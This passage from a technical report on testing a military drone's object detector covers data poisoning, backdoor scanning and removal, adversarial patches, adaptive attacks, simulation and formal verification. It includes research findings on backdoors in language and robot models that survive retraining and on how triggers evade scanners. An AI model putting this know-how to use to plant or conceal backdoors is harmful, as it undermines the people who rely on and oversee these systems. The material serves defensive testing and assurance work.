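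None of these results is for a small detector like our drone's. For such a detector, it would matter a great deal whether an attack depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset. *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Avengers Labs offers 5 million frames for training. An attacker who needed to poison 1 percent of them would have to plant 50,000 frames, which curators might well notice. If 250 were enough, only one frame in 20,000 would be poisoned. Souly and colleagues suggest that large models can learn from fewer examples, which may explain why extra clean text didn't dilute the attack. A small detector may lack this ability, so 250 images may not be enough to poison one, but it would still be wrong to assume that a large dataset is safe because of its size.

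### Searching a finished model for backdoors

A buyer often receives a finished model without its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran the TrojAI programme to find out whether a buyer could still detect a backdoor. The programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and ran the research teams' detectors on models the teams hadn't seen.

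Most detectors worked in one of two ways. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the model's weights. It is fast, but it works best on small models and when there is a set of similar models to compare against. Trigger inversion calculates a pattern that pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, then checks whether the pattern works suspiciously well. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, though it takes much more computing.

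The table gives the best trigger-inversion results from several rounds. The AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Type of model | Round | AUC | Models in test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | September 2022 | 0.86 | 216 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 | 144 |
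| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 | 185 |
| Learned policies in a simple simulated world | July 2023 | 1.00 | 238 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | February 2024 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Language models | April 2024 | 1.00 | 12 |

The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 models, and all the backdoored ones had triggers that worked more than 95 percent of the time. The testers later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers. Results varied, and the worst detector performed close to random guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable triggers made little difference, lowering the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05.

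Even a trigger that works 7 percent of the time could be enough to fake a truck, because our drone needs only 20 detections in 300 images.

The scanner most relevant to the drone is ODSCAN, which checks object detectors for tampering. It correctly judged 94 percent of 594 models, while scanners adapted from those for image classifiers averaged 61 percent. It took a few hundred seconds per model, compared with an average of 50 hours for some older methods.

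In practice, backdoors are probably much rarer than in TrojAI, where about half the models had one. If a share p of models has a backdoor, the scanner detects a share t of these and wrongly flags a share f of clean models, the probability that a flagged model really has a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and ODSCAN correctly classifies 94 percent of both backdoored and clean models (t = 0.94, f = 0.06). Only about one alarm in 65 is then genuine. A clean result is more useful, since it lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 16,000. This holds only for backdoors like those the scanner was tested on. Scanners built for one TrojAI round often did poorly on models from another, and a military's own object-detection model may differ at least as much from the models in the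 programme.

Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues found "natural trojans", patterns that fool a clean model because it has learned a misleading shortcut. In clean object detectors, such patterns can work more than half the time, about as well as some of the triggers that ODSCAN recovers from backdoored ones. An opponent can exploit both kinds of pattern, so a tester should take the alarm seriously whatever the pattern's origin, although the origin does matter to someone investigating the supplier.

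Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. TrojAI's best method for street-sign classifiers added a second network to correct the model's internal values, but the triggers still worked 7 percent of the time. Deleting suspicious weights left the triggers working 24 percent of the time and lowered accuracy to 51 percent on models that never had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal remains unsolved.

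Another approach is to check each input during use. The method in *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* caught at least 97 percent of inputs with a trigger when 1 percent of the training data was poisoned, and wrongly flagged between 1 and 7 percent of clean inputs. At those rates, 300 clean images from a pass over the truck would produce 3 to 21 false alarms. The method depends on how the model divides its attention between text and image, so it won't work unchanged on a detector with no text input.

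### Retraining on battlefield data

The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* reports that Ukraine's platform gives allies constantly updated data. The RACER software takes a day to retrain for new terrain. This speed is an advantage. If our drone keeps missing trucks under a striped tarpaulin, its developers can collect images of such trucks, retrain the model and send out a repaired version within days.

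The repair can also create a new weakness. If nearly all the new images with striped tarpaulins show trucks, the model may learn that a striped tarpaulin means a truck. The opponent can then drape one over a pile of crates to make the model mistake it for a truck. He could have planned this by using the tarpaulins until the developers added such images to the training data. Every image would be genuine and every label correct, so neither the curators nor a check for altered files would find anything wrong. To reveal the weakness, a test would have to include tarpaulins without trucks underneath.

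Test results also go out of date quickly. If a full test takes four weeks and developers release a new version every day, the vehicle could be 28 versions ahead of the test report.

Continual learning, in which a system keeps updating itself after deployment, makes testing harder because there may be no fixed version to test. Areej points out in Homeland Security Newswire that certification may become less reliable once such a weapon encounters new conditions, and that an opponent can use camouflage, deception or electronic warfare to distort what it learns. The argument is sound, but the 2026 drone incidents she discusses did not involve weapons adapting to battlefield data. Developers can avoid much of the problem by letting vehicles collect data while keeping their models fixed until people have tested a new version.

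Retraining does not reliably remove an existing backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor in a language model slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) presents backdoors for vision-language-action models that are meant to survive a user's retraining on clean data, and includes trials on a real robot arm. A buyer who retrains a supplier's model for local terrain therefore still has to scan it for backdoors.

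### Records, signatures and retests

A provenance record lists where each image came from, who labelled it and which model versions were trained on it. If a supplier turns out to be untrustworthy, developers can find the affected versions and retrain without that supplier's data. But the record can't show whether the scene in an image was staged. It is also harder to use in systems like Scaleout's, where ground stations share changes to the model instead of images. The central team can record which station sent a change, but it can't inspect the images used to produce it.

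A digital signature lets the vehicle check that a model file came from the approved developer and that nobody has altered it since. This protects the file between packaging and the vehicle, as long as the signing key stays secret. It does not protect against tampering at points 1 to 4 in DARPA's diagram, because a developer who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data will sign the backdoored model.

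Locked data platforms mainly protect against data theft. Mukhina reports that up to 12 British companies can train models on Ukraine's data without the data leaving the protected system. But the finished models may still reveal something about their training data. And if all 12 companies train on the same poisoned images, their models may all fail in response to the same trigger, in which case buying from a second company would add little protection.

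Retesting catches general damage and, if the tests cover the right environments, local damage too. But repeating the old test will miss a backdoor for the same reason the first test did. At least some of the test images should also come from people and cameras that had no part in collecting the training data. Gosselin-Malo (2026), in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*, describes a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian companies can both train and validate their models. If somebody alters labels before developers split the data into training and test sets, both sets will contain the same errors, and a model that has learned those errors will score higher.

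Testers can also run the old and new versions on the same recordings and examine the images for which their outputs differ. This needs no labels and quickly shows what an update has changed, but it misses a backdoor that both versions share, or one whose trigger isn't in the recordings.

The National Academies recommend strong cyber defence as the first protection, since testing can't cover every trigger. They also suggest that testers simulate a backdoor attack and check whether the system's run-time monitor detects the failure. Testers can evaluate backdoor scanners similarly, by planting known backdoors in copies of the drone's own model, mixing these with clean copies and counting how many of the backdoors the scanner finds. The result is a detection rate for the model they intend to field, but only for the kinds of trigger they planted.

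## Measuring robustness in the laboratory and in simulation

Testers who plant a backdoor know which failure to look for, but when they test the effects of haze, vibration or an adversarial patch, they must first decide what counts as a failure and which conditions to leave out. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes comprehensive testing as no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in a model's input can alter its output. A laboratory assessment therefore tests a few chosen claims about the system.

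### An assessment from start to finish

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the EU's AI Act, divides a robustness claim into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". For our drone, the performance that has to hold up is the share of trucks the detector finds. The claim also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that reported a truck in every field would find all the trucks. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the right balance between the two errors depends on the task. A shop may accept false alerts to catch most shoplifters, and a video filter for children should block some harmless films rather than let a harmful one through. Both errors matter for the drone, since missing the truck ends its mission and 20 false detections are enough to make it register a truck that isn't there.

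Suppose the test team allows one false detection per 100 images and sets the following pass marks for trucks 50 to 150 metres away. All the figures are illustrative.

| Condition | Share of trucks the detector must find | Share it found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90% | 92% |
| Haze, visibility one kilometre | 75% | 80% |
| Clear air, strongest patch tried | 60% | 55% |

The threat model for the patch test assumes an opponent who has a copy of the detector and can lay one printed patch of up to a square metre on the truck's roof before the drone arrives. The opponent can't change the patch during the flight or alter the camera's data. The robustness claim doesn't cover a fully painted truck or a decoy, so the team must test those separately or report that it hasn't.

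The test images should come from the drone's own camera and show trucks the developers have never seen. But Lee, Conover and colleagues (2022) note in *Validation of object detection in UAV-based images using synthetic data* that developers often validate drone detectors on data collected for unrelated tasks. Once developers have tuned a model to the test images, those images are training data, and the model's next score on them will be too high.

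The team then tests one patch of random noise and three computed patches. The detector finds 83 percent of trucks with the random patch, and 71, 63 and 55 percent with the computed ones. Covering part of the roof therefore accounts for about 9 points of the loss, and the pattern of the most effective patch accounts for another 28.

Each of the three computed patches hides some trucks that the others don't, so only 48 percent of the trucks are detected in all three tests. Laboratory studies that combine attacks usually report this lower figure as robust accuracy. But our opponent can't use a different patch for each image, so 55 percent describes his situation better. If he learned which patch suits which truck, he could bring the detection rate closer to 48 percent.

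The detector passes in clear air and in haze but fails the patch test. The team can average the clear-air and haze results if it knows how common haze is. With haze on three days in ten, the detector finds about 88 percent of trucks (0.7 × 92 + 0.3 × 80). The patch result should not be included in that average, because the opponent decides how often the drone meets a patch. The team should report that result, 55 percent, separately as the worst it found. It should also describe the attacks, images and pass marks, since Owotogbe and colleagues found that differences in these make robustness results hard to compare.

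An average can also hide where the errors occur. In *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems*, Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) mapped the errors of a detector for drone video and found most of them near the edges of the image. Such errors would hardly affect a drone that keeps its target centred, but they could matter for one that sweeps a field to find its target.

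### Simulating haze, blur and distance

Photographing trucks in every kind of weather would take years, so testers alter photographs they already have. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced a standard set of such alterations, including fog and defocus blur, for ImageNet, a widely used image collection. It also introduced sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, such as by shifting one pixel at a time, because a fragile model's predictions vary erratically across them. On our drone, a label that kept switching between truck and van would make the estimated distance jump too.

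General-purpose alterations like these don't represent any particular camera. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) funds more specialised tools through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC). Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* explains that JATIC addresses the problem of each military programme developing its own test tools, with little assurance that they will work together. Kitware, a software company, contributes the Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK), which alters test images to imitate field conditions. Testers can combine it with DataEval, which, according to OpenTeams, checks for statistical differences between training and operational data.

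NRTK simulates blur and noise using pyBSM, a program that models how a camera forms an image. NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* lists the camera properties a tester can vary, including focal length, aperture, pixel size and how efficiently the sensor converts light into a signal. NRTK's overview tutorial adds the sensor's altitude, the range to the target, the aircraft's speed and a weather model.

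With our drone's camera, a three-metre truck spans 60 pixels at 150 metres and 30 pixels at 300. Software can simulate the 300-metre view from an image taken at 150 metres by merging pixels, then adding blur from the optics and vibration. It should add sensor noise last, because merging pixels would average much of the noage away. It can't simulate the 150-metre view from an image taken at 300 metres, which lacks detail that the camera would record at 150, and it can't show the truck from another side.

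Haze scatters light, which lowers contrast. A common approximation for each pixel is

$$I_{\text{haze}} = t\,I + (1-t)\,A, \qquad t = e^{-3.9\,d/V}$$

Here, I is the pixel's brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the haze itself, d is the distance to the object, V is the visibility, and t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera directly. With visibility of one kilometre, a truck 150 metres away keeps about 56 percent of its contrast with the ground, and one 300 metres away keeps about 31 percent. A test that applies the same haze to the whole picture would not reproduce this difference.

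NRTK's haze tool takes a strength, an optional map of distances and a sky colour. According to NRTK's *Haze Simulation Module*, the tool doesn't model the full physics of the atmosphere. The strength is a number without a unit, so a tester has to relate it to visibility in metres before using it to check our claim.

In *How to Stress-Test Your AI Models Without Collecting New Data*, RichardWebster and Veenhuis demonstrate the tool on a small detector and one drone photograph. They raised the haze strength from 0 to 2.7 across 30 settings. The detector's average precision fell almost in a straight line and reached zero at a haze strength of about 2.5. Small and distant objects had already disappeared at about 1.0. They conclude that operating above 1.5 would require further training or other countermeasures.

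The procedure is useful, but testing one photograph gives little evidence about the detector. The score compares the detector's output on the foggy image with its output on the clear one, so an object it missed in clear air never counts as an error. RichardWebster and Veenhuis say the detector kept finding objects near the bottom of the picture for longer because their distance map put the densest fog at the horizon. But the code they print doesn't pass a distance map to the tool, and without one the tool treats everything as equally far away. If they ran the code as printed, the detector probably lost the distant objects first because they were small.

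NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision* lists no simulation for shadows, clouds, glare from reflecting surfaces or unfamiliar viewing angles. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* (2026) describes the toolkit's results as "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them as the only validation. By February 2026 the developers had checked that the code worked as intended, but they were still comparing its output with real degraded images. They also warn that applying blur and then noise may not reproduce what happens when both occur together. Our detector's 80 percent in simulated haze is therefore a reason to test it on flights in real haze, where the figure may differ.

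### Covering combinations of conditions

Weather, distance and vibration can all change at once. Ten conditions with two settings each produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a team that has to fly each one or label images for it. A designed experiment tests a small selection in which every pair of conditions appears in all combinations of their settings. For three conditions with two settings each, four runs are enough.

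| Run | Air | Distance | Camera | Trucks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | 50 m | Steady | 97% |
| 2 | Haze | 50 m | Vibrating | 84% |
| 3 | Clear | 150 m | Vibrating | 87% |
| 4 | Haze | 150 m | Steady | 76% |

The two clear runs average 92 percent and the two hazy ones 80 percent, which are the figures in our assessment. Haze lowers the average by 12 points. The same comparison for the other columns gives 9 points for distance and 1 point for vibration.

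That last figure may be misleading. The same four results would arise if vibration lowered the detection rate by 6 points, and haze lowered it by 7 points at 50 metres but 17 at 150. A fifth run, with haze, a distance of 150 metres and a vibrating camera, could show which explanation is right. If the three effects add up, the detector should find 75 percent of trucks in that run and just pass. If haze has a larger effect at 150 metres, the detector should find 70 percent and fail.

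Testing every pair of settings instead of every combination saves more runs as the number of conditions grows. Seven conditions with two settings each have 128 combinations, but eight well-chosen runs cover every pair of settings, and 16 cover every group of three. This works well for testing natural robustness, because most natural failures probably involve only a few conditions. It works poorly for testing robustness against an opponent, who can look for a rare combination that the test plan left out.

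### Why a weak attack gives false comfort

If a tester's search for a harmful patch fails, either no such patch exists or the search was too weak to find one. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy. If the team tries more patches under the same threat model, our detector's 55 percent can only stay the same or fall.

A defence can make this problem worse by blocking the attack's search without removing the weakness. Most white-box attacks calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the model's confidence. Suppose a developer adds a step that rounds each pixel value to one of a few levels. Most tiny changes then have no effect, so the calculation no longer shows which changes would help, and the attack stops. A larger change may still fool the model, and an attacker who knows about the rounding can find it by calculating as if the step weren't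 there. An attack redesigned for a particular defence is called an adaptive attack.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year and found that seven relied on this kind of obstruction. Adaptive attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Researchers then began to include adaptive attacks when they tested their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences whose developers had tried to do this, and got past all of them. They chose the defences as teaching examples, so the result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. But it shows that a developer's own adaptive test is weak evidence of robustness, and that someone else should attack the model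 too.

Military testers may lack the access they need to test adversarial patches properly. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) notes that they have to check performance claims without seeing the model or its training data. They can still test haze, which requires only the model's outputs. To test a patch, they would have to use weaker black-box attacks or compute the patch on a substitute model, and would probably overestimate robustness. A buyer who wants a meaningful patch test should therefore secure access to the model's weights in the contract.

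### Testing the attacks themselves

Even a well-known attack can be weak if the software that runs it is poor. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, describe AttackBench, which compares attacks on the same models with the same limit on computing. It records how robust accuracy falls as the attack may change the image more, then scores each attack by its optimality:

$$\text{optimality} = \frac{A_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{A_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

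Here A_attack is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the size of the change. A_0 is the area if accuracy never fell, and A_best is the area when the best attack in the collection is used on each image. If A_attack is 85, A_0 is 100 and A_best is 40, the attack reduces the area by 15 and the best attacks reduce it by 60, so the attack's optimality is 15/60, or 25 percent.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 attacks on nine networks. The APGD attack scored 90.9 percent in one software library but 26 percent in another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, on the same set of small images. The researchers attribute such gaps to details like the number of times an attack restarts from a new point. A tester using the weaker version could easily mistake a vulnerable model for a robust one.

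This matters to the military because IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox is among the tools in CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* describes HEART, an extension that IBM developed with JATIC for uses such as drones. The poor score was for one attack, and a later version may have fixed the problem. Testers can check their own copy by running that attack on a model that other attacks are known to defeat.

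Choosing a single size of change can mislead as well. Suppose the team compares our detector with a rival using patches of different sizes:

| Patch area | Our detector | Rival detector |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 92% | 88% |
| 0.25 m² | 84% | 82% |
| 0.5 m² | 73% | 76% |
| 1 m² | 55% | 66% |

Our detector performs better than the rival detector against small patches but worse against large ones, so a test at one patch size would show only one of these results.

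*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in published rankings of image classifiers. The usual ranking relies on AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and on one permitted size of change to the image. Varying that size moved all ten models in the paper's ImageNet comparison by at least two places under one way of measuring the change.

They also built new sets of attacks that divide a fixed amount of computing among their members, because strong attacks tend to fail on different images. They tested the sets on 13 defences they hadn't used to build them. The new set did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 when they measured a change by its overall size across the image, and on 10 when they measured it by the largest change to any pixel value. These sets are a better starting point for testing, but testers can't tell from them how much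 damage other attacks would do. The attacks change the pixels of stored images, so testers would need a separate set of patch attacks to assess a patch on a truck.

DARPA tried to make such tests easier to repeat through Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a programme that began in 2019. Two Six Technologies built the programme's test bed, Armory. A tester names the data, model, attack and defence in a configuration file, and Armory runs the evaluation, so another team can repeat it or change one part. GARD also supported work on IBM's toolbox. For physical attacks, the research organisation MITRE produced APRICOT, a collection of more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places.

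These tools are probably GARD's most useful legacy for a test team because they make it easy to repeat known attacks after every model update. But they can't make an old attack adaptive, so someone still has to study each new defence and devise an attack against it.

### Letting a program search for failures

A closed-loop simulation can show what happens after the detector makes a mistake, which stored images can't. The simulator draws an image, the detector and policy respond, the simulated drone moves, and the simulator draws the next image from the new position. Missing a truck may make the drone turn away, or it may bring the drone closer and give it a better view.

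If only one mission in 10,000 fails, random testing would take 10,000 runs on average to find the first failure. An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next one. It needs a score that shows how close each mission came to failing, such as the number of truck detections above the 20 our drone needs. If a low sun reduces that number from 200 to 60, the program tries more missions with a low sun and varies the truck's heading or the drone's height. It stops when a mission fails or the allotted computing time runs out.

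*SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) applied this approach to groups of drones. It searched for missions in which false GPS signals sent to one simulated drone would make another hit an obstacle. It used a map of how the drones influenced one another to choose promising pairs, then adjusted the attack according to how close the second drone came to the obstacle. It found a collision in 48.8 percent of cases on average, about ten times as often as random search and in about a third of the time.

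The comparison is good evidence that guided search saves effort. The 48.8 percent figure measures how often the program found a problem in a simulator with one widely used control method, so it does not estimate how often spoofing would cause a crash in service.

An adaptive search deliberately runs difficult missions more often than they would occur, so the share of its runs that fail is not the failure rate to expect in service. Suppose 40 of 200 runs fail, all of them with a low sun over snow, and the search has run such missions 50 times as often as the drone would meet them. Each failure should then count as one fiftieth of a failure, which gives an estimated failure rate of 0.4 percent instead of 20 percent. Weather records can supply these weights, but no such frequencies exist for an opponent's choices, so there the team should report the worst mission it found and how long the search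 took.

### Measuring the simulator's errors

A simulator may make the detector's task too easy by leaving out dirt, or too hard by showing trucks that look unlike real ones. To check for this, testers can fly the drone in some real conditions, reproduce the same flights in the simulator and compare the detector's results. This is more reliable than having a person judge whether the images look realistic, because detectors rely partly on textures that people hardly notice.

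Suppose the team does this for eight combinations of weather and distance. On average the simulated detection rate is 3 points too high, and the error varies between combinations with a standard deviation of 4 points. For another combination of the same kind, the range that should contain the simulator's error 95 percent of the time is

$$\bar{d} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{n}} \;=\; 3 \pm 2.36 \times 4 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{8}} \;\approx\; 3 \pm 10$$

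Here d̄ is the average error, s is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of combinations, and t is a factor from statistical tables that allows for the small sample. The simulator's rate may therefore be from 7 points too low to 13 points too high, so if it gives 80 percent, the real rate could be between 67 and 87 percent. Since our pass mark in haze is 75 percent, we can't tell from the simulation whether the detector passes.

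The range assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the new combination resembles the eight measured ones. Flights in summer haze, for example, don't test how well the simulator reproduces snow. An adaptive search makes the second assumption less likely to hold, because it looks for the lowest score, which may occur where the simulator is least accurate. The team should therefore repeat the failures it finds in a more detailed simulator or, where that is safe, in flight. It should also fly a few missions that are easy in the simulator, because otherwise it would never discover failures that occur only outdoors.

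Seif and colleagues recommend recording how realistic each test was and working out how the results of different tests relate to one another. In their example, they compare a detector's performance on video-game scenes and on real combat footage, and use drones with better and worse cameras. They call for new methods of combining such results but don't offer a finished one. Until one exists, a team shouldn't pool 10,000 simulated missions with 20 real flights as if they were the same kind of evidence, because the simulated missions would far outweigh the real flights.

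### When a detector's score predicts the mission

The patch lowered our detector's score to 55 percent. The drone takes 300 images on each pass and needs 20 detections, so whether the lower score endangers the mission depends on how the errors are distributed among the trucks. All three cases in the table produce the same score.

| How the 55 percent arises | Detections per pass | Passes with at least 20 detections |
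|---|---|---|
| The detector finds every truck in 55% of images | About 165 | Nearly 100% |
| It finds half the trucks in all images and half in 10% | 300 or about 30 | About 99% |
| It finds 55% of trucks in all images and 45% in none | 300 or 0 | 55% |

The score predicts mission performance directly only in the last case, where the detector either detects a truck throughout the pass or, as with the striped tarpaulin, never detects it. In the other cases, the score greatly underestimates mission performance. The team can tell the cases apart by grouping its test images by pass and counting the passes with fewer than 20 detections, which takes almost no extra work once it has the images.

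Similar gaps occur with cars. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), random noise in the camera images lowered a score for labelling the parts of a road scene from 0.66 to 0.43. In closed-loop driving, the same type of noise reduced the success rate from 100 to 86 percent in one setting and to 98 percent in another. The labelling and driving results appear to come from different models, so they don't show how a model's score relates to its own driving, but they suggest that a large drop in an image score can accompany a small drop in completed drives.

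The success rate can also hide degraded performance. In the setting where 86 percent of drives succeeded, jitter in the successful drives rose from 2.8 to 44.8 percent. A drone that jerked this way but reached its truck would also count as a success, but it would have less margin for wind and its photographs might be blurred. Testers should therefore record how smoothly the drone flew in each simulated mission and how many detections it had to spare, as well as whether it brought back the photograph.

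## Mathematical proofs and limits enforced during operation

Simulated missions and test flights cover only some of the conditions a vehicle may meet, so it could still fail in untested ones. A mathematical proof can rule out such failures for a stated set of inputs. With or without such a proof, developers can also add a simple monitor that overrides a learned controller in flight.

### What a proof about a neural network states

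A proof about a network f has the form

$$\text{for every } x \in X:\quad f(x) \in Y$$

where X is a region of inputs and Y is the set of permitted outputs. A program called a solver looks for an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it finds one, this counterexample refutes the property, and anyone can check it by running the network. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in X, including those nobody would have thought to test.

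The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined a prototype of it. The original design looked up its advice in a table whose size, more than 2 gigabytes, raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. Engineers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of encounters can cover every value of a continuous input.

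Each network receives five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The system chooses which of the 45 networks to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. The network then scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees a second) and a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees a second). The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

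One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked says that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. In symbols,

$$\left.\begin{aligned}&1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad |\theta| \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10\\ &v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960\end{aligned}\right\}\;\Rightarrow\; s_{\text{clear}} > \min_j s_j$$

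Here ρ (rho) is the distance to the other aircraft in feet, θ (theta) is its direction and ψ (psi) its relative heading, both in radians, and the two speeds are in feet per second. The right-hand side means that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score s.

Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they checked it on. But the two aircraft are at most 550 metres apart and closing at 590 metres a second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. Even if a strong turn began at once, it would move the aircraft only about seven metres sideways in that time. The proof guarantees that the network advises a turn, not that the turn prevents a collision. Proving that the aircraft would avoid each other would require combining the proof with a model of how they move, which Katz and colleagues suggest as future work.

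### How the solver splits cases

Each network has 300 internal units. A unit computes a weighted sum z and outputs max(0, z), so it is either off, with an output of 0, or on, passing z through unchanged. Once the solver has set each unit to on or off, the network is a set of linear equations, and standard methods can settle the question quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off combinations, a 91-digit number and too many to check one by one.

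A tiny network shows why splitting a proof into cases helps. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, and its output is the sum of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Each unit can reach 1, so adding their separate limits proves only that the output never exceeds 2. But if x is positive or zero, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1. These two cases cover every input, so the output never exceeds 1.

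Katz and colleagues' solver avoids most splits. It temporarily lets units break the on-off rule, solves the linear part and then corrects the offending units. It splits a unit into two cases only after correcting it five times. It also narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often shows that a unit must be on or must be off. After the solver had split about a tenth of the units, this narrowing often determined whether each of the others was on or off. Checking the head-on property took about 1,240 splits per network.

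| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, slow aircraft: the score for "clear" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
| Distant, slow aircraft: "clear" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: the advice is never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
| Slower aircraft ahead, flying the same way: the advice is never "clear" | 42 | All proved |
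| Six properties, each for one network | 6 | 4 proved, 1 refuted, 1 unfinished |

The refutations had different causes. The 35 networks that violated the second property tend to repeat their previous advisory, which Katz and colleagues considered acceptable, so the property was stricter than the designers wanted. The single refutation in the last row revealed a real discrepancy between the network and the original table, and the team planned to retrain that network. A solver's result doesn't distinguish between these cases, because the solver only checks whether the network satisfies the property as written.

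### From five numbers to camera images

Solvers have become much faster. Katz and colleagues needed an average of 2.7 hours for each network on which they proved the first property. In the 2026 competition for such tools, three solvers settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems in less than two minutes per problem, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Better hardware explains part of the gain. The competition grew to 11 teams and 30 sets of problems in 2026, from 8 teams and 25 sets in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

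The size of the region X now limits proofs more than the size of the network does. The winner proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In ACAS Xu, engineers can describe a dangerous encounter by ranges of distance and speed, but nobody has a formula for "all images that contain a truck". Most proofs about images therefore start from one photograph and cover small changes to it.

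These changes are often very small. One set of 100 problems tests whether a classifier still recognises an indoor object when the camera moves slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. Our reconnaissance drone covers that distance in half a millionth of a second. The best tools proved that the classifier still recognises the object in 93 of the problems and disproved it in 6.

Proofs succeed for fewer images when they must cover larger changes to the pixels. Kaulen trained classifiers for the competition using a method that makes them easier to verify. One network classified 83.5 percent of 32 by 32 pixel photographs correctly. For 66.0 percent of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the network would stay correct if every pixel value changed by up to 2 of 255 brightness levels. A network trained for changes of up to 8 levels was correct on only 57.2 percent of the photographs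 and provably correct under such changes on 35.5 percent. The competition also includes an object detector, but it is a much smaller version of a well-known one and takes 52 by 52 pixel images. A 640 by 640 image from a drone has about 150 times as many pixels.

Another approach uses a second network that draws camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The solver then checks whether the first network's distance estimates from these images stay close to the chosen value. This is almost the property we would want for a report such as "truck, 300 metres ahead". The winning solver proved the property in 8 of the 21 problems, refuted it in 12 and left one unsettled. The proofs cover only images that the drawing network can produce, so they don't apply to dust or a tarpaulin it has never drawn.

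Solvers can also be wrong. The organisers rejected 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. These included both false proofs and claimed violations without a valid counterexample. Rounding errors are one cause, and Katz and colleagues had warned that their solver's arithmetic did not fully guarantee its results. The organisers eventually want tools to output proofs that another program can check. Until then, a test team should confirm any important proof with a second solver.

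### The certified radius

Following an image through every unit of a large detector takes a lot of computing. Randomised smoothing avoids this by using only the model's outputs. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each and returns the model's most common answer. A small change to the original image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one and an answer with a clear majority can't change.

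Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter calculated how large the change can be in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The answer stays the same for every change smaller than the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

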